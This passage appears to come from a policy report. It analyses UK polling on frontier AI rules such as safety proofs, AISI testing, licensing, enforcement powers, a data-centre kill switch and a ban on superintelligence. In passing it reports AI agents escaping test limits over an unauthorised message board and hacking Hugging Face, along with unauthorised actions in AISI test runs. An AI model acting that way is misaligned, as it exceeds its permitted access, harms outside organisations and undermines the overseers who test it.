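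Diffusion presents its own 85% as the latest point in a steady rise in support, after the 62%, the 72% and an Ada Lovelace Institute result of 89% for putting safety before speed. It says question wording does not explain the rise, but only the 62% and the 72% come from the same question. Adding the King's College London figure of 66%, from four months after Diffusion's survey, would make support appear to fall by 19 points, which is no more believable than the steady rise.

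The trend from the repeated question ends in November 2024, so it cannot show whether the delays to the AI bill, or the incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026, changed anyone's mind. King's College London describes its survey as the first wave of a tracker, so a second wave could provide another trend, starting from 66%.

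## Should developers have to show that a model is safe before release?

Parliament could require a developer to prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it, have an outside body such as AISI test the model first, or forbid release without a licence. Polls tend to report these options under similar headings, although they demand very different things of a company. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has recommended that US legislators combine all three, with the burden of proof on the developer.

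### What each rule would demand

Outside testing is the closest to what AISI already does with companies' consent. Governments have set up similar bodies in ten other countries, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A law would have to define which models it covers, how early the company hands them over and how much access the testers get. The company has to cooperate but doesn't have to show that its model is safe, so it has obeyed the law even if the testers miss a danger. An independent audit is usually broader, since the auditor can also look at the company's security, its internal use of models and how it decides that a release is safe.

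Under a licensing law, a developer needs official permission to build or release certain models. A licence might require anything from little more than registration and a fee to a full demonstration that the model is safe, so people who tell a pollster that they support licensing may have different laws in mind.

Under such a rule, developers would have to show that their models are safe, most likely by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For a model that is good at hacking, the objective might be that its release does not make serious cyberattacks much more likely. The developer might argue that its safeguards block harmful requests, and offer test results as evidence. It might limit the scope to use through its own servers, where it can monitor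 what people do. Developers can choose methods that suit a particular system, and outsiders can check the argument for flaws because it is explicit.

Showing that a model is safe before release is the hardest of the rules to satisfy, partly because somebody has to decide how safe a model must be. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The government hasn't yet done so for frontier AI.

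The evidence is also difficult to produce, because clean test results can't rule out rare failures. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in its 122 test runs of July 2026. If it had recorded none, the true rate could still have been as high as 2.4% per run, because at that rate 122 runs in a row would be clean about one time in 20 (0.976¹²² ≈ 0.05). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs. Even then, the result would hold only for use that resembles the tests, and people use general-purpose models in ways that no tester has thought of.

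A strict requirement for proof could therefore work as a ban on some models. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI seems to accept this for superintelligent systems, which he told Perrigo nobody should pursue "until we know how to prove that they're safe". A law that required only a reasonable safety case, judged by a regulator, would allow many more models to be released. Respondents could read "prove" in a poll question as either standard.

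### ControlAI's three results

Perrigo reported that 87% of respondents to ControlAI's January 2025 poll would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. This was both the most demanding rule in the poll and the most popular. ControlAI reported 82% support for compulsory testing of advanced models by AISI and 71% for a licensing regime.

In its summary, ControlAI describes the 87% as support for "a safety regime for AI development". The matching figure suggests that both descriptions refer to the same question, but they mean different things. A safety regime could consist of rules about how companies build models, without requiring them to prove anything before release.

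Neither account gives YouGov's exact wording, or the shares who opposed each measure or answered "don't know". The published figures imply that at most 13% opposed proof of safety, 18% opposed testing and 29% opposed licensing. Actual opposition was probably well below these limits. In ControlAI's 2023 poll, about a fifth of respondents gave no view on the more technical proposals. If the same share gave no view on licensing, only 9% opposed it, and 89% of those with a view supported it. The 16-point gap in support between proof of safety and licensing might then reflect unfamiliarity with licensing more than dislike of it.

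ControlAI adds that respondents "consistently and decisively" preferred a government-supervised framework to "the current unregulated approach", but gives no percentage. If the question used the word "unregulated", it described the existing system unfairly and gave respondents more reason to favour any proposed rule.

### Do other surveys agree?

The Ada Lovelace Institute got very similar results in late 2025. Parker reports that 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products and services "until they are proved to be safe, even if this slows things down". Support for mandatory safety testing was 82%, the same as in ControlAI's poll. Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster reads to them, which can inflate results like the 89%. That does not seem to be the main reason for the high figure here, because only 38% agreed that keeping up with other countries on AI was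 important even if this meant lighter rules.

The Ada Lovelace question does include a drawback, slower roll-out, but that is easier to accept than the possibility that a useful product never arrives because nobody can prove it safe. The question also covers AI products in general, from chatbots to software for sorting job applications, and many of these are easier to prove safe than a frontier model.

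People may be applying to AI an expectation they have of ordinary goods. 5Rights Foundation's *New polling finds the public want platforms proven safe before use* makes this comparison with toys, food and household appliances. It reports a 2026 YouGov poll for the Online Safety Act Network, a campaign network, in which 75% said that AI chatbots must be designed to be "fully safe" before anyone can use them. Physical products don't meet that standard. Their makers remove the dangers they can, guard against the rest and accept that some risk remains, and regulators have had decades to settle how much is acceptable. The wide support for "fully safe" therefore suggests that people were endorsing the principle of safety before sale rather than a particular threshold.

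The same poll's more prominent figure, 84%, is about social media platforms, not frontier AI. It measures whether people were convinced that requiring proof of safety would keep users safe, which is slightly different from whether they supported the requirement.

### The "four in five" who want testing for harms

Another widely reported result needs similar care. In *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows*, Figueiredo (2026) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that four in five adults wanted compulsory testing for AI-related harms before products go on sale. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to get it removed, sponsored the survey. The polling company Savanta interviewed 2,204 UK adults online between 6 and 9 March (Savanta, 2026).

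The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports that 82% were in favour of regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe by design, and 78% agreed that AI companies should have to test for AI-related harms before release. MLex rounded both figures to four in five.

It is less clear whether respondents were thinking of AI as a whole or of tools that generate abuse imagery, because the charity's press release omits the full wording and order of the questions. As the charity describes them, the questions were about AI systems and products in general. But the release opens by applying the 82% to "uncensored" AI systems, and the rest of it is about tools that generate abuse imagery.

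The Internet Watch Foundation also wants a different kind of test from AISI's work on cyberattacks and loss of control. Its *AI-generated child sexual abuse* calls for testing to ensure that nobody can adapt a system to produce such material. That would apply to image and video generators that are far from the frontier in other respects. The charity welcomed provisions in the Crime and Policing Bill that let designated bodies, including itself, test models for this purpose, but pointed out that they permit testing without requiring it.

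| Rule | Survey | What it covered | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety before release | Perrigo, January 2025 | AI systems | 87% |
| Proof of safety before roll-out, even if slower | Parker, late 2025 | AI products and services | 89% |
| Design that is "fully safe" before use | 5Rights Foundation, 2026 | AI chatbots | 75% |
| Compulsory testing by AISI | ControlAI, January 2025 | Advanced AI models | 82% |
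| Mandatory safety testing | Parker, late 2025 | AI in general | 82% |
| Compulsory testing for AI-related harms | Internet Watch Foundation, March 2026 | AI products | 78% |
| Licensing regime | ControlAI, January 2025 | AI development | 71% |

The three results on compulsory testing are within four points of each other, although one sponsor was worried about superintelligence, another about the social effects of AI and the third about child abuse. This makes it unlikely that one sponsor's wording produced the majority. It also suggests that the answers would not change much if the question named a different tester or harm, so the 82% for testing by AISI is weak evidence that people want AISI in particular to do it. The government has had its own evidence since 2023, when it published the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* around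 the time of the Bletchley Park summit. The survey found widespread support for testing across nine countries.

### Why YouGov's own figure for audits is so much lower

In August 2026 YouGov asked what rules should be in place to prevent "rogue AI", and 42% chose independent audits before deployment. The most popular choices were legal liability for damage (64%) and stricter government regulation of AI testing practices (61%). Industry self-regulation and voluntary codes came last with 24%.

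The question followed reports of AI systems that had got into other organisations' computers during internal testing. In probably the best-known case, several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July, using a message board that nobody had authorised, and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised the case with the AI minister in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) and asked how confident he was that developers' safety evaluations before release were robust enough.

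The four shares add up to 191%, so YouGov must have let people choose more than one rule, and respondents chose nearly two on average. For a separate question, about who bears the most responsibility for such incidents, the shares add up to 99%, which is consistent with one answer per person and rounding. On that question, 56% named the company that built and deployed the system, and only 8% named the government or regulators.

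People may support a rule on a list like this without ticking it. For example, 82 out of 100 people might say yes if a pollster asked whether testing should be compulsory, but only 42 of them might tick checks before release when shown a list of rules. The other 40 would also support the checks but tick only liability and stricter regulation, either because those seem more important or because two answers feel like enough. The same opinions would then produce 82% support on the yes-or-no question and 42% on the list.

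Polling on liability gives a rough idea of how much the format matters. Support was 82% when ControlAI's 2025 poll asked about it as a single proposal and 64% when it appeared on YouGov's list, a drop of 18 points. Support for checks before release fell by 40 points. If the list format lowered support for both by about the same amount, about 22 points of that fall remain unexplained. This is only one comparison, between polls 19 months apart, but it suggests that the list format was not the whole reason.

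The options themselves probably explain much of the rest. ControlAI asked about tests by a government institute, and YouGov about audits by an unnamed third party, which some people may trust less. Respondents who ticked stricter government regulation may have assumed that it included audits. The incidents also happened while the companies were still testing their systems, so an audit just before deployment could have come too late to prevent them. The 61% for regulating "testing practices" should not count as support for compulsory pre-deployment testing, because after agents had broken out during tests, many respondents would have taken that phrase to mean stricter rules on how companies run their tests.

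American polls show that outside checks can get much more support when people are asked about them separately from other options. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 89% of US adults supported mandatory independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, which is very close to the option that 42% chose in YouGov's poll. Gallup found that 97% of Americans thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but only 54% said the government should create the rules for private companies.

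A list can also make an option look more popular than a straight choice would. In YouGov's poll, 24% chose self-regulation from a list, but only 10% of Diffusion's respondents preferred voluntary guidelines to stronger law. YouGov let people tick both voluntary codes and legal liability, so some of the 24% probably wanted both. The yes-or-no results are a better guide for a minister deciding whether a testing law would meet public resistance. The list is more useful for deciding what to put first in a bill, and liability came well ahead of audits on it.

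## Should the AI Security Institute be able to enforce rules and block models?

To keep a model that does badly in testing off the market, someone would need legal authority to enforce safety rules, and perhaps to block the model altogether. Polls have found large majorities in favour of both powers. They are much less useful for deciding whether AISI should hold those powers, which policy specialists disagree about.

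### Who should enforce the rules?

In ControlAI's January 2025 poll, 74% supported making AISI a regulator. YouGov interviewed people a few weeks before ministers renamed the institute, so the question used its old name, the AI Safety Institute. That name may have affected the answers, because people who had never heard of the institute had little else to judge it by. "Safety" could suggest protection from faulty products, while "security" could suggest protection from hackers and hostile states.

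According to Perrigo, Labour's pledge to put the institute into law meant "giving it power to act as a regulator", but a body can have a basis in law without being a regulator. Someone who liked Peter Kyle's plan for an arm's-length institute might have answered yes without wanting AISI to punish anybody. If the question named Labour, some answers may also reflect feelings about the party.

Another figure attributed to this poll, 79% support for a new AI regulator, is hard to trace. It appears in neither Perrigo's article nor ControlAI's published summary. ControlAI reported 79% in its 2023 poll, but that was the share who wanted technology companies to be liable for harm. The figure for a new regulator is not safe to quote until someone finds it in YouGov's tables.

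The Ada Lovelace Institute found more support for a regulator that did not have to be AISI. In its late 2025 poll, 89% favoured an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. Hersey (2025) noted in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* that the results came out a day after the technology minister effectively dismissed an overarching AI bill.

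"Independent" can mean independent of the companies, of ministers or of both. Many respondents probably wanted both, since 84% also feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies before the public interest. The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is not independent of ministers. The 89% therefore can't be counted as either support for or opposition to giving powers to AISI as it stands.

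| Proposed enforcer | Survey | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, as a regulator | ControlAI, January 2025 | 74% | — |
| A global watchdog | ControlAI, October 2023 | 78% | 8% |
| The government, with powers to investigate, audit and halt | Diffusion, December 2025 | 78% | 10% |
| An independent regulator with enforcement powers | Ada Lovelace Institute, reported by CIR Magazine, late 2025 | 89% | — |

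If 74% of the public would say yes to AISI and 89% to an independent regulator, at least 63% would say yes to both (74 + 89 − 100). The 15-point gap therefore does not show that people prefer a separate regulator. Some of it could come from respondents who had no view on AISI because they did not know it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute asked in November 2024 who should be most responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely. An independent regulator and the companies developing AI tied on 58%. People under 45 leaned towards the companies and people over 55 towards the regulator. Someone who chose the companies could still want a strong enforcer, just as a restaurant is responsible for its kitchen but a council inspector can close it.

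In the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute survey of November 2022, 41% chose an independent regulator, 17 points below the 58% in the later survey. But two options each received 58% in the later survey, so respondents could choose more than one. The figures are comparable only if respondents could choose as many options in the earlier survey.

### How well known is AISI?

The best evidence comes from Diffusion, which asked people in December 2025 how favourably they saw various institutions and public figures. On AISI, 54% expressed no opinion, the highest share for any institution on the list. Its net favourability (the favourable share minus the unfavourable share) was −8. If the other 46% all held a favourable or unfavourable view, about 19% were favourable and 27% unfavourable.

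The 46% figure is an imperfect measure of awareness, because some people know of a body but have no opinion of it, and others rate bodies they have never heard of. The second group is probably much larger for an institute that rarely deals with the public, so the share who knew of AISI may have been well below 46%.

Diffusion attributes the score more to obscurity than to hostility. Obscurity explains why so few people gave an opinion, but not why those who did were more often negative. They may have been reacting to the words in the name. "AI technology companies" scored −24, and most people in the same survey distrusted the government to control AI, so a government body with "AI" in its name had two disadvantages.

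Independent regulators scored +26, higher than any other institution that Diffusion tested. Diffusion concludes that the public strongly prefers an independent regulator to AISI in its present form, but respondents rated the two separately and never had to choose between them. The comparison is also between a real organisation and a general category whose name includes the approving adjective "independent". A fairer comparison would have been with a named regulator such as Ofcom, which oversees broadcasting and online safety and has had many chances to make unpopular decisions.

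With recognition so low, most of the people ControlAI polled can hardly have been judging the institute's record. The 74% were approving the role described to them, and might have approved it for any official body that sounded competent.

Diffusion's more recent UK AI Compass is good evidence that the public supports government enforcement of some kind, particularly because 44% strongly preferred it and only 2% strongly preferred trusting leading AI companies to manage safety voluntarily. Diffusion's website says that 78% want "the AI Security Institute, or similar" to have real powers, but the full report describes a choice between trusting the companies and giving the government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky systems. On that description, AISI was not one of the options.

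### Should anyone be able to stop a model?

Support for a blocking power is nearly as broad. ControlAI reports that in an October 2023 YouGov poll, 70% said the government should have the power to prohibit the release of AI models. It did not report how many disagreed. Its summary mentions no condition for using the power, such as a failed safety test, so some people may not have supported the power because it sounded unlimited.

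A year later the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute found even wider agreement. They asked how important it was for the government or independent regulators, and not just private companies, to have each of four powers:

- to stop the use of a harmful AI product;
- to monitor the risks of AI systems actively;
- to develop safety standards;
- to get information about safety from developers.

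The institutes chose these powers because a future AI bill might include them. Of those polled, 88% said the first power was important, and more than 75% rated the powers "very important".

Asking people how important a power is tests their support only weakly, because they can call it important without thinking about who would use it or what its drawbacks would be, and few would call protection from serious harm unimportant. It is also unclear how much harm respondents had in mind. The report describes the power in one place as applying if a product "causes harm", and in another as applying if somebody judges that it poses a risk of serious harm. Only the second version would let officials act on a test result before anyone was harmed.

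The surveys also cover powers that would be used at different stages. Blocking a release stops a model before the public can use it, so the authority has to predict harm from test evidence. Withdrawing a product comes later, when there may be evidence of actual harm but also customers who depend on the product. Withdrawal works when a model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch off access, but it works badly for an open-weight model, since people who have downloaded a copy can keep running it. Shutting down a data centre, a building full of computers that store data or run software, is a cruder measure. It could stop a dangerous model within minutes, but it would also stop everything else running in the building, which might include hospital and payroll systems.

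Someone could reasonably support withdrawing a model once its harm is visible, but oppose blocking a release because of a forecast. Others might take the opposite view, because withdrawal comes too late for a model that can help someone make a weapon. Diffusion's word "halt" covers all three powers, so we cannot tell from its 78% figure which one people meant.

A British block on release also faces a practical objection. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argues that Britain would find it hard to block releases globally without coordinating with other countries, and that restricting a model only in Britain would do little for safety. A hacker abroad could use the model to attack a British hospital even if British customers couldn't buy it. The paper still recommends including enforcement powers in the bill, partly to show developers that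 compliance matters. Respondents may partly share the objection, since 78% backed a global watchdog, but ControlAI asked about the two powers separately and didn't ask which would work.

### The "kill switch" amendment

The proposal that got furthest in Parliament in 2026 was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers order a shutdown in an emergency. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who proposed it, told the Commons on 2 June that Britain lacked the capability "to pull the plug" on a dangerous AI cyberattack, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). The ControlAI campaign says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with him on the proposal. Eleven other MPs signed it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

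Sobel's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would allow regulations that give the technology secretary power to shut down a data centre or an AI system that it runs. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network has been compromised, that an AI system has caused or contributed to this, and that the result is a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

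Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Failing to do so would be an offence. If ministers had to close premises or turn off systems themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the order or award compensation. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering any shutdown.

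This is much narrower than the power that 70% supported in 2023. If AISI found that an unreleased model could carry out a devastating cyberattack, the minister could not use the kill switch, because nothing would yet have been compromised. The kill switch also would not reach a model running in an American data centre, where an attack on Britain might well originate.

Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes Andrea Miotti of ControlAI as saying the amendment would also help if the government believed that somebody was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. The text does not obviously cover that case, because it applies to AI systems that are available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, and a secret system would be available to neither. ControlAI also says that the amendment defines superintelligence,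 but the term appears only in a list of dangers that ministers would have to cover in six-monthly reports, as one example of systems that can escape human oversight and threaten national security.

The government had not endorsed the proposal when Computer Weekly reported on it. MPs considered it on 16 June in a debate on a large group of amendments, which Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones later put forward a similar power in the Lords, which suggests that the Commons had passed the bill without one. The 70% and 88% figures do not show support for this amendment, because neither question was about closing data centres.

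### Should AISI become the regulator?

In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI proposes turning AISI into an independent regulator under the science department, with a board that could order models or applications to be shut down. Developers would need a licence to train any model using more than 10²⁵ calculations (FLOP). Data centres capable of more than 10¹⁷ calculations per second would need a second kind of licence, and companies building applications on licensed models would need a third. The regulator would also ban some abilities, including superintelligence and escape from a controlled environment.

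A data centre at the second threshold would need more than three years at full speed to reach the first (10²⁵ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds). The scheme would therefore cover many sites much too small to train a frontier model, and would go well beyond letting AISI enforce its test results. People who backed AISI as a regulator did not necessarily want the whole scheme.

The Tony Blair Institute also wants AISI to have a basis in law, but as a technical body with no power to punish companies. It says AISI's relationship with the companies depends on trust in its expertise, and becoming a regulator would undermine this. A developer that expects help finding flaws has a reason to explain how its safeguards work and where they tend to fail. If the same officials could fine it or delay its product, its lawyers would tell the engineers to share only what the law required. The paper compares AISI to the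 National Physical Laboratory, which develops measurement standards and leaves enforcement to others.

Under this plan, AISI would monitor and publicly report whether companies complied, and existing regulators would do most of the enforcement. A new frontier AI regulator might follow, and until then ministers could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence. The paper's contributors included people from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, companies that such a regulator might oversee, though contributors did not necessarily endorse every point. Hersey (2025) reports in *UK think tank calls for better-resourced regulators not new legislation for AI* that, a year later, the think tank called for better-resourced regulators rather than an all-encompassing AI bill.

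ControlAI's supporters can fairly reply that goodwill has not made AISI's access to models secure, since the government spent weeks in 2026 working to keep it. A regulator could demand a model even if the company didn't trust the regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's own plan also weakens its argument, because a cautious company would have reason to hold back from AISI if AISI's evidence could lead to a fine, even if a minister signed the penalty notice.

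Another argument for giving AISI these powers is its expertise. When the paper appeared, the government had allocated about £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade and £10 million to build existing regulators' AI capabilities. A new regulator would take years to set up, by the paper's estimate, and would have to compete with AISI for the same few specialists.

The reply to ControlAI is that AISI could compel a company to hand over software and documents, but would struggle to make an engineer volunteer a suspicion. AISI would also have a conflict of interest if it licensed a model that later caused a disaster, because it would have to investigate its own decision. Britain separates these roles in aviation, where one body regulates safety and another investigates accidents. In medicines, though, a single agency both licenses products and runs laboratories that test some of them, so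 both arrangements can work.

A compromise would be to give AISI a legal right of access to models and leave penalties and blocking to a separate regulator. This would solve the problem of companies declining to share models and keep some distance between the testers and the enforcers, but companies would still have an incentive to say as little as possible.

No poll can establish how companies would behave. A poll could still find out which arrangement people prefer once they know what each involves. It should first ask whether they had heard of AISI before that day, and include an invented organisation in the same list. If 10% claimed to know the invented one, AISI's own recognition would need a similar discount. The pollster could then explain that AISI is a government body that tests advanced AI models with the companies' permission, and ask something like this:

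> Some people think this institute should be able to enforce safety rules, because it already has the experts. Others think a separate regulator should enforce them, because companies may share less with an institute that can punish them. Which is closer to your view?

Respondents would also need to be able to answer "neither should have new powers" or "don't know", and half of them should see the two arguments in reverse order. For the second issue, the pollster could randomly ask half the sample about blocking a release after a failed test and the other half about withdrawing a product after it has caused harm. With 1,000 people in each half and support near 80%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.5 points before weighting, so a gap as large as the 18 points between the 70% and the 88% would be easy to detect.

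## Do Britons want superintelligent AI banned?

In both polls that ControlAI commissioned, 60% of respondents supported banning "smarter-than-human" AI, far fewer than the 82% who supported compulsory testing. Support changes a lot with the wording. About 75% supported stopping AI that develops rapidly or can break out of its environment, but only 17% in a 2024 Public First poll wanted to ban new AI research straight away.

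### What ControlAI asked

The October 2023 questions were about the goals of government policy and a possible treaty, while the January 2025 questions were mostly about what the law should prohibit. The wording below follows ControlAI's summaries and, for the three prohibitions, Perrigo's fuller descriptions.

| Proposal | Poll | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| An international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI | Oct 2023 | 60% | — |
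| A policy goal of preventing AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities | Oct 2023 | 74% | — |
| Preventing superhuman AI outright, not just delaying it | Oct 2023 | 60% | — |
| Slowing down the increase in AI capabilities | Oct 2023 | 57% | 24% |
| Outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI | Jan 2025 | 60% | — |
| Prohibiting AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful | Jan 2025 | 63% | — |
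| Prohibiting AI that can escape its environment | Jan 2025 | 75% | — |
| Halting the quick development of superintelligence | Jan 2025 | 73% | — |

ControlAI reported opposition only for the slowdown, on which 19% must have had no view. An American poll gives some idea of the missing figures. *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI, which wants a pause in AI development, includes an AI Policy Institute poll about a treaty to ban any "smarter-than-human" AI. In that poll, 49% of Americans were for the treaty and 20% against, which leaves 31% with no view.

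If the share of Britons who were unsure about the treaty matched the American share, only 9% opposed it. If it matched the share of Britons who were unsure about the slowdown, 21% opposed the treaty, and supporters still outnumbered opponents by nearly three to one.

### Why fewer people want a ban than want testing

In January 2025, 87% of respondents backed a law requiring proof of safety and 60% backed a ban, so at least 27% must have supported the law without supporting the ban. These views are compatible because, under a proof-of-safety law, a developer could still release a superintelligent system after proving it safe. Someone hoping for new medicines might want that. A ban would prevent those benefits however safe the system was.

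People also know about testing from cars and medicines, but superintelligence is much less familiar. Dupont and colleagues found in Public First's 2024 survey that 40% of UK adults had not known that leading AI labs were trying to build it.

"Smarter-than-human" is vague, too. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, and a fifth of Public First's respondents thought that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. They may have thought a ban would cover the next version of ChatGPT. Half of all respondents thought that AI would have to feel emotions to be as smart as a human, so they may have imagined something much further off.

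Support also seems to depend on the danger a question brings to mind. The three prohibitions in the 2025 poll were equally strict, but the one on AI that can escape its environment got 15 points more support than the one on smarter-than-human AI. Escape is plainly a failure of control, while greater intelligence could be good or bad, and self-improving software may sound like an ordinary update.

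Support is also higher when the question mentions speed. In 2023, 74% wanted policy to prevent AI from *rapidly* acquiring superhuman abilities, but only 60% wanted to prevent those abilities outright. The gap was even bigger in the American poll, where 70% supported preventing AI from "quickly" reaching superhuman capabilities and 49% supported the treaty. Someone who would accept superintelligence after decades of careful work could say yes to the questions about speed and no to a ban, so the 73% who favoured halting the "quick development" of superintelligence in 2025 should not count as supporters of a permanent ban.

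### Has support for a ban stayed the same?

The 60% results from 2023 and 2025 come from different questions, so they do not show whether opinion held steady. The 2023 question proposed an international treaty, which would bind other countries as well as Britain. The 2025 question, as Perrigo describes it, was about outlawing development. If a treaty was always ten points more popular than a national law, support for bans would have risen by ten points between the two polls, and if a national law was always more popular, support would have fallen.

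The other 60% figure from 2023, for preventing superhuman AI outright, is closer to support for a ban because the summary mentions no treaty. But a government can try to prevent superhuman AI without making its development a crime, for example by refusing to fund research or sell chips. Both polls also came when AI escaping its environment was still hypothetical, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

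### Remain voters, Leave voters and everyone else

ControlAI's 2023 release contains figures that look impossible. It puts support for the treaty at 60% overall, 60% among people who voted Remain in the EU referendum and 69% among those who voted Leave. If everyone polled had voted in the referendum, the overall figure would be about 64%.

The likely explanation is that many respondents had not voted in the referendum, or had been too young. When YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,745 adults in Great Britain a few days later, 681 had voted Remain and 651 Leave, which leaves 413 people, or 24%, who had done neither or did not say. If ControlAI's poll had the same mix, support in this remaining group would have to be about 46%:

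(60 − 0.390 × 60 − 0.373 × 69) / 0.237 ≈ 46

YouGov's counts are from before weighting. If the group made up a third of the weighted sample, its support would be about 51%. Neither figure is surprising, because people who do not vote tend to follow politics less closely and probably answered "don't know" more often. The answers about a global AI watchdog fit this explanation. Remain voters (85%) and Leave voters (81%) both supported the watchdog more than the whole sample did (78%), so everyone else must have supported it less, at about 62% given YouGov's mix of respondents. The same release gives the wrong year for the referendum, so a misprint is still possible, but the figures can be explained without one.

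More surprisingly, Leave voters were keener than Remain voters on an international treaty, by nine points. With groups of the size YouGov interviewed, the margin of error on the difference is about five points before weighting, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. Leave voters were slightly less keen on the watchdog, as you would expect of people more sceptical of international bodies. In the treaty question, they may have been responding mainly to the ban. If so, the 60% is better evidence of what people think about superintelligence than about treaties.

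### What happens when people have more options

Public First asked UK adults whether trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. Only 21% thought so, while 51% called it a bad idea and 28% said neither. More people (60%) thought it dangerous, so at least 9% thought it dangerous but didn't call it a bad idea.

Dupont and colleagues report that 70% of respondents thought people would use superintelligent AI to create new weapons, and 38% thought it would try to destroy human civilisation. Only 27% expected it to speed up economic growth radically, and 16% expected it to end war. Fear of human extinction may be one reason to support a ban, since 24% thought there was more than a 10% chance that superintelligence would cause it within a century, but far more people expected new weapons.

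Many of these people still did not want to slow down. Asked to weigh the benefits and risks of advanced AI, 40% wanted slower development, 35% wanted to keep the current pace and 10% wanted to accelerate. Support for slowing down was 17 points lower than in ControlAI's poll eight months earlier, probably mostly because that poll did not offer the option of keeping the same pace. Someone mildly worried about AI might support a slowdown when the alternative is to oppose it, but choose "the same pace" when that is an option.

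In the poll where 17% wanted an immediate ban on new AI research, respondents could also call a policy unnecessary for now. Another 40% thought the ban a bad idea, and about half the public were open to it at some point. It was the only policy on the list that more people rejected than wanted immediately. The 17% understates support for a ban on superintelligence alone, because most AI research has nothing to do with superintelligence and a ban on all of it would stop work on cancer scans and weather forecasts. ControlAI's 60% may overstate that support, because respondents do not seem to have been able to answer "not yet".

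### What the bill would prohibit

ControlAI has since turned the idea into a draft law, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which it published on 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who had proposed the kill switch, introduced it the next day under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. He told MPs that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The law firm adds that bills introduced this way very rarely pass.

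ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an AI system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage the country's security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare the system with human intelligence.

The bill's definition sets a different test from the one in the polls. A model that was better than any scientist at designing drugs but could not hack, manipulate people or make weapons might well count as "smarter than human", but it would not meet the bill's definition. A model that could disable police and military networks would meet it, even if it were worse than most people at everyday tasks.

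The parallel American bill matches the polls more closely. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability and any that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

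A definition based on what a system could do to the state has a practical problem, which is that nobody may know whether a system meets it until the system exists. ControlAI's draft therefore also restricts what it calls precursors. Ministers would have to set precautions against material improvements in four skills when AI systems can use them independently:

- attacking computer systems;
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts;
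- acquiring money;
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons.

Automated AI research would be a crime whether or not it came near superintelligence. The draft describes such research as AI systems doing a substantial part of AI development without a person approving their aims and methods at each stage. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

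The ban on automated research resembles the ban on self-improving AI that 63% supported, but also covers AI that generates training data for other models or designs the chips they run on. The most popular prohibition in the poll concerned escape from a controlled environment, which is not one of the four skills. The closest of the four is the ability to break into computer systems, and ministers could add other skills.

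These restrictions could apply well before anyone was close to building a superintelligence. Frontier models are already good at hacking and are improving quickly, so a developer that trained a better one in Britain might breach the rules on precursors. How often that happened would depend on regulations that ministers had yet to write and that the bill requires to be proportionate to the risk. Neither ControlAI's summary of the 2025 poll nor Perrigo's article mentions precursors or prison sentences, so the 60% is evidence of support for the bill's aim but not for most of its contents.

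The draft gives the new powers to the home secretary, not to AISI, though 74% of respondents wanted AISI to become a regulator. The home secretary could delegate enforcement to a public authority.

### Why the government refused

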